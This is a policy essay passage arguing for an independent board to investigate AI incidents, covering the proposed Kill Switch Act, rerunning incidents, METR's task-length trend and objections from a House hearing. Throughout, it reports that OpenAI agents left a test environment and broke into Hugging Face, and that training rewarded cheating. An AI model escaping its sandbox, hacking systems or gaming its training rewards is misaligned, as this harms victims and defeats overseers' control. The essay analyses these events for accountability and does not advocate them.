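The Kill Switch Act's exemption for testing is a serious flaw. TechRepublic points out that it may put the Hugging Face break-in outside the Act, because the break-in began as an internal evaluation. Lawyers could dispute this, since the bill defines one kind of exempt testing as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which gives the drafters some excuse. But when the sponsors announced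 the bill on 23 July, they cited the break-in as an example of the danger and left the exemption in.

These proposals would all do a different job from a body that checks models before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June asked companies to let the government test their models' hacking abilities up to 30 days before wider release. California has enacted two laws that cover audits and independent safety assessments, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. These checks may prevent some failures, but when a model that passed them causes harm, someone other than the assessor should find out why.

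Any federal bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Behaviour that may not repeat

A model's output is partly random, so an agent that broke into a website on Monday may do the same task harmlessly on Tuesday. If it misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts, an investigator who repeats the task 100 times has about a 10 percent chance of seeing the problem. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 3,000 attempts.

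On the other hand, an AI board could rerun an incident thousands of times, whereas an air crash investigator cannot fly the same aircraft into the same storm again. With the preserved model, its instructions and a copy of its tools, the board could estimate how often a failure occurs, then change one thing and measure the difference. This could settle questions that cannot be settled in finance, where nobody can rerun the 2008 crisis with tighter lending rules. The reconstruction would be imperfect, because websites change and an agent may act differently in a simulation, so the original logs would still be the best evidence of what happened the first time.

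A public report may help attackers or competitors. A board could publish its conclusions promptly and hold back the details of a weakness until companies had fixed it. Training methods stay valuable for longer, so investigators could inspect the records at the company and publish their finding without revealing the method. They could check OpenAI's claim that training had rewarded cheating, for example, in this way. The Kill Switch Act would go too far toward secrecy. It would exempt everything non-public that companies submit from freedom of information laws, and it would not require a technical account to be published later.

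Experts are scarce, and a government salary is unlikely to compete with a frontier developer's. A party system like the NTSB's would let the board borrow engineers from the company under investigation. Rival developers could send people too, though they might learn things the company wants to keep private.

A board would also need AI to review millions of transcripts, as Anthropic did, so it would depend on a product of the industry it was investigating. It could use one developer's model to examine another's agents, and have people check a sample of the results.

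### Tenfold in a year

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. At that rate, the length would double 3.3 times during a 12-month investigation, a roughly tenfold increase.

| Investigation | Time taken | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
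|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face | 36 days after it admitted involvement | 1.3 times |
| Federal Reserve on Silicon Valley Bank | 7 weeks | 1.4 times |
| British report on WannaCry | About 6 months | 3 times |
| NTSB on the Washington collision | 12 months | 10 times |
| NTSB on Bordulac | 22 months | 70 times |

METR's longest current figure is 27 hours. If the trend continued for a year, models would be completing tasks that take a person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The trend may not continue, METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a tenfold increase in task length doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous. But an agent that can do nearly seven working weeks of a person's work has many more chances to find a way out of a test, so a safeguard that a board approved at the start of its investigation might be useless by the end.

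Some lessons would last anyway, especially those about how the companies set up their tests, handled warnings and notified victims. The remedies (clear authority to stop a test, checking the network connection, a named contact in each government) would work just as well with a model ten times as capable. Railways and chemical plants have had to learn similar lessons.

Findings about a particular model will age much faster. The exact route that agents used to get online may close within days, and developers may stop using a training method that rewarded cheating in one model before they train the next. Numerical limits, such as how many agents one person can supervise, are especially likely to go out of date. The finding that impossible tasks encouraged misbehaviour is somewhere in between. It will probably matter for as long as developers train models by scoring them on tests, but nobody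 knows how long that will be.

A board could publish in stages to keep up. The NTSB issued its urgent recommendation on Route 4 about six weeks after the Washington collision. At the current rate, METR's measure would grow by only about 30 percent in that time. An AI board could warn other developers within days, publish the basic facts within a month or two, and spend the rest of the year on causes likely to outlast the model.

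### The case against a board

At a House hearing on 2 December, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how effective a rule could be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then. METR's rate supports his point, since it implies growth of a hundredfold to a thousandfold over that period. Such rapid change is a strong objection to detailed technical rules, but a weaker one to a standing team of investigators, who can start on a failure that happened last week. It is also a reason to set the team up early, because the CSB and England's health care investigators took a long time to start work.

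Burlison also wanted to know, before Congress wrote new laws, where existing ones were inadequate. One gap is in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. It requires specific intent to access a computer without permission, but in many of the 2026 cases no human had asked for a break-in.

Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, made a better version of the argument at the hearing. He said the Hugging Face incident and others like it "trace back to human decisions", because people designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. The law can require those people to take reasonable care. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Chilson favoured using the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can already investigate developers' data security.

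Chilson is right about the human decisions, but that is also a good reason to investigate them fully. The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive practices, so it might have no case if a company had behaved reasonably by the standards of the time and its agents still broke into a hospital. Other developers would still badly need to know what had happened. A regulator could employ separate investigators for such cases, but it would have to publish their criticisms of its own rules. The controversy over moving England's health care investigators into the inspectorate also suggests that witnesses would worry about who else might see their evidence.

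Reporting laws can't replace investigators either, at least at the present pace of implementation. The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents was once cited as a reason not to give the Cyber Safety Review Board subpoena power. At the December hearing, Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology was still warning of gaps if the government didn't implement the law.

Congress could do more of the investigating itself. Hawley has opened an inquiry into the OpenAI agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. In July, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) had called for a congressional investigation, and House Democrats have promised more inquiries from January. Committees can issue subpoenas and start quickly. But their members move on when the subject stops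 being news, and they want to win arguments about regulation, which makes it hard for them to promise a frightened engineer that nobody will be blamed.

Regulatory capture is the hardest objection to answer. A board's best investigators would probably come from frontier developers and might hope to go back. Congress could make them sell their shares in AI companies and wait before taking a job at one, but each condition would shrink an already small pool of candidates. Publishing the evidence, as the NTSB does in its dockets, would help more. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, similarly called for the release of the agents' activity traces for independent study. With the traces, other researchers could check OpenAI's and METR's differing accounts of what the agents were looking for.
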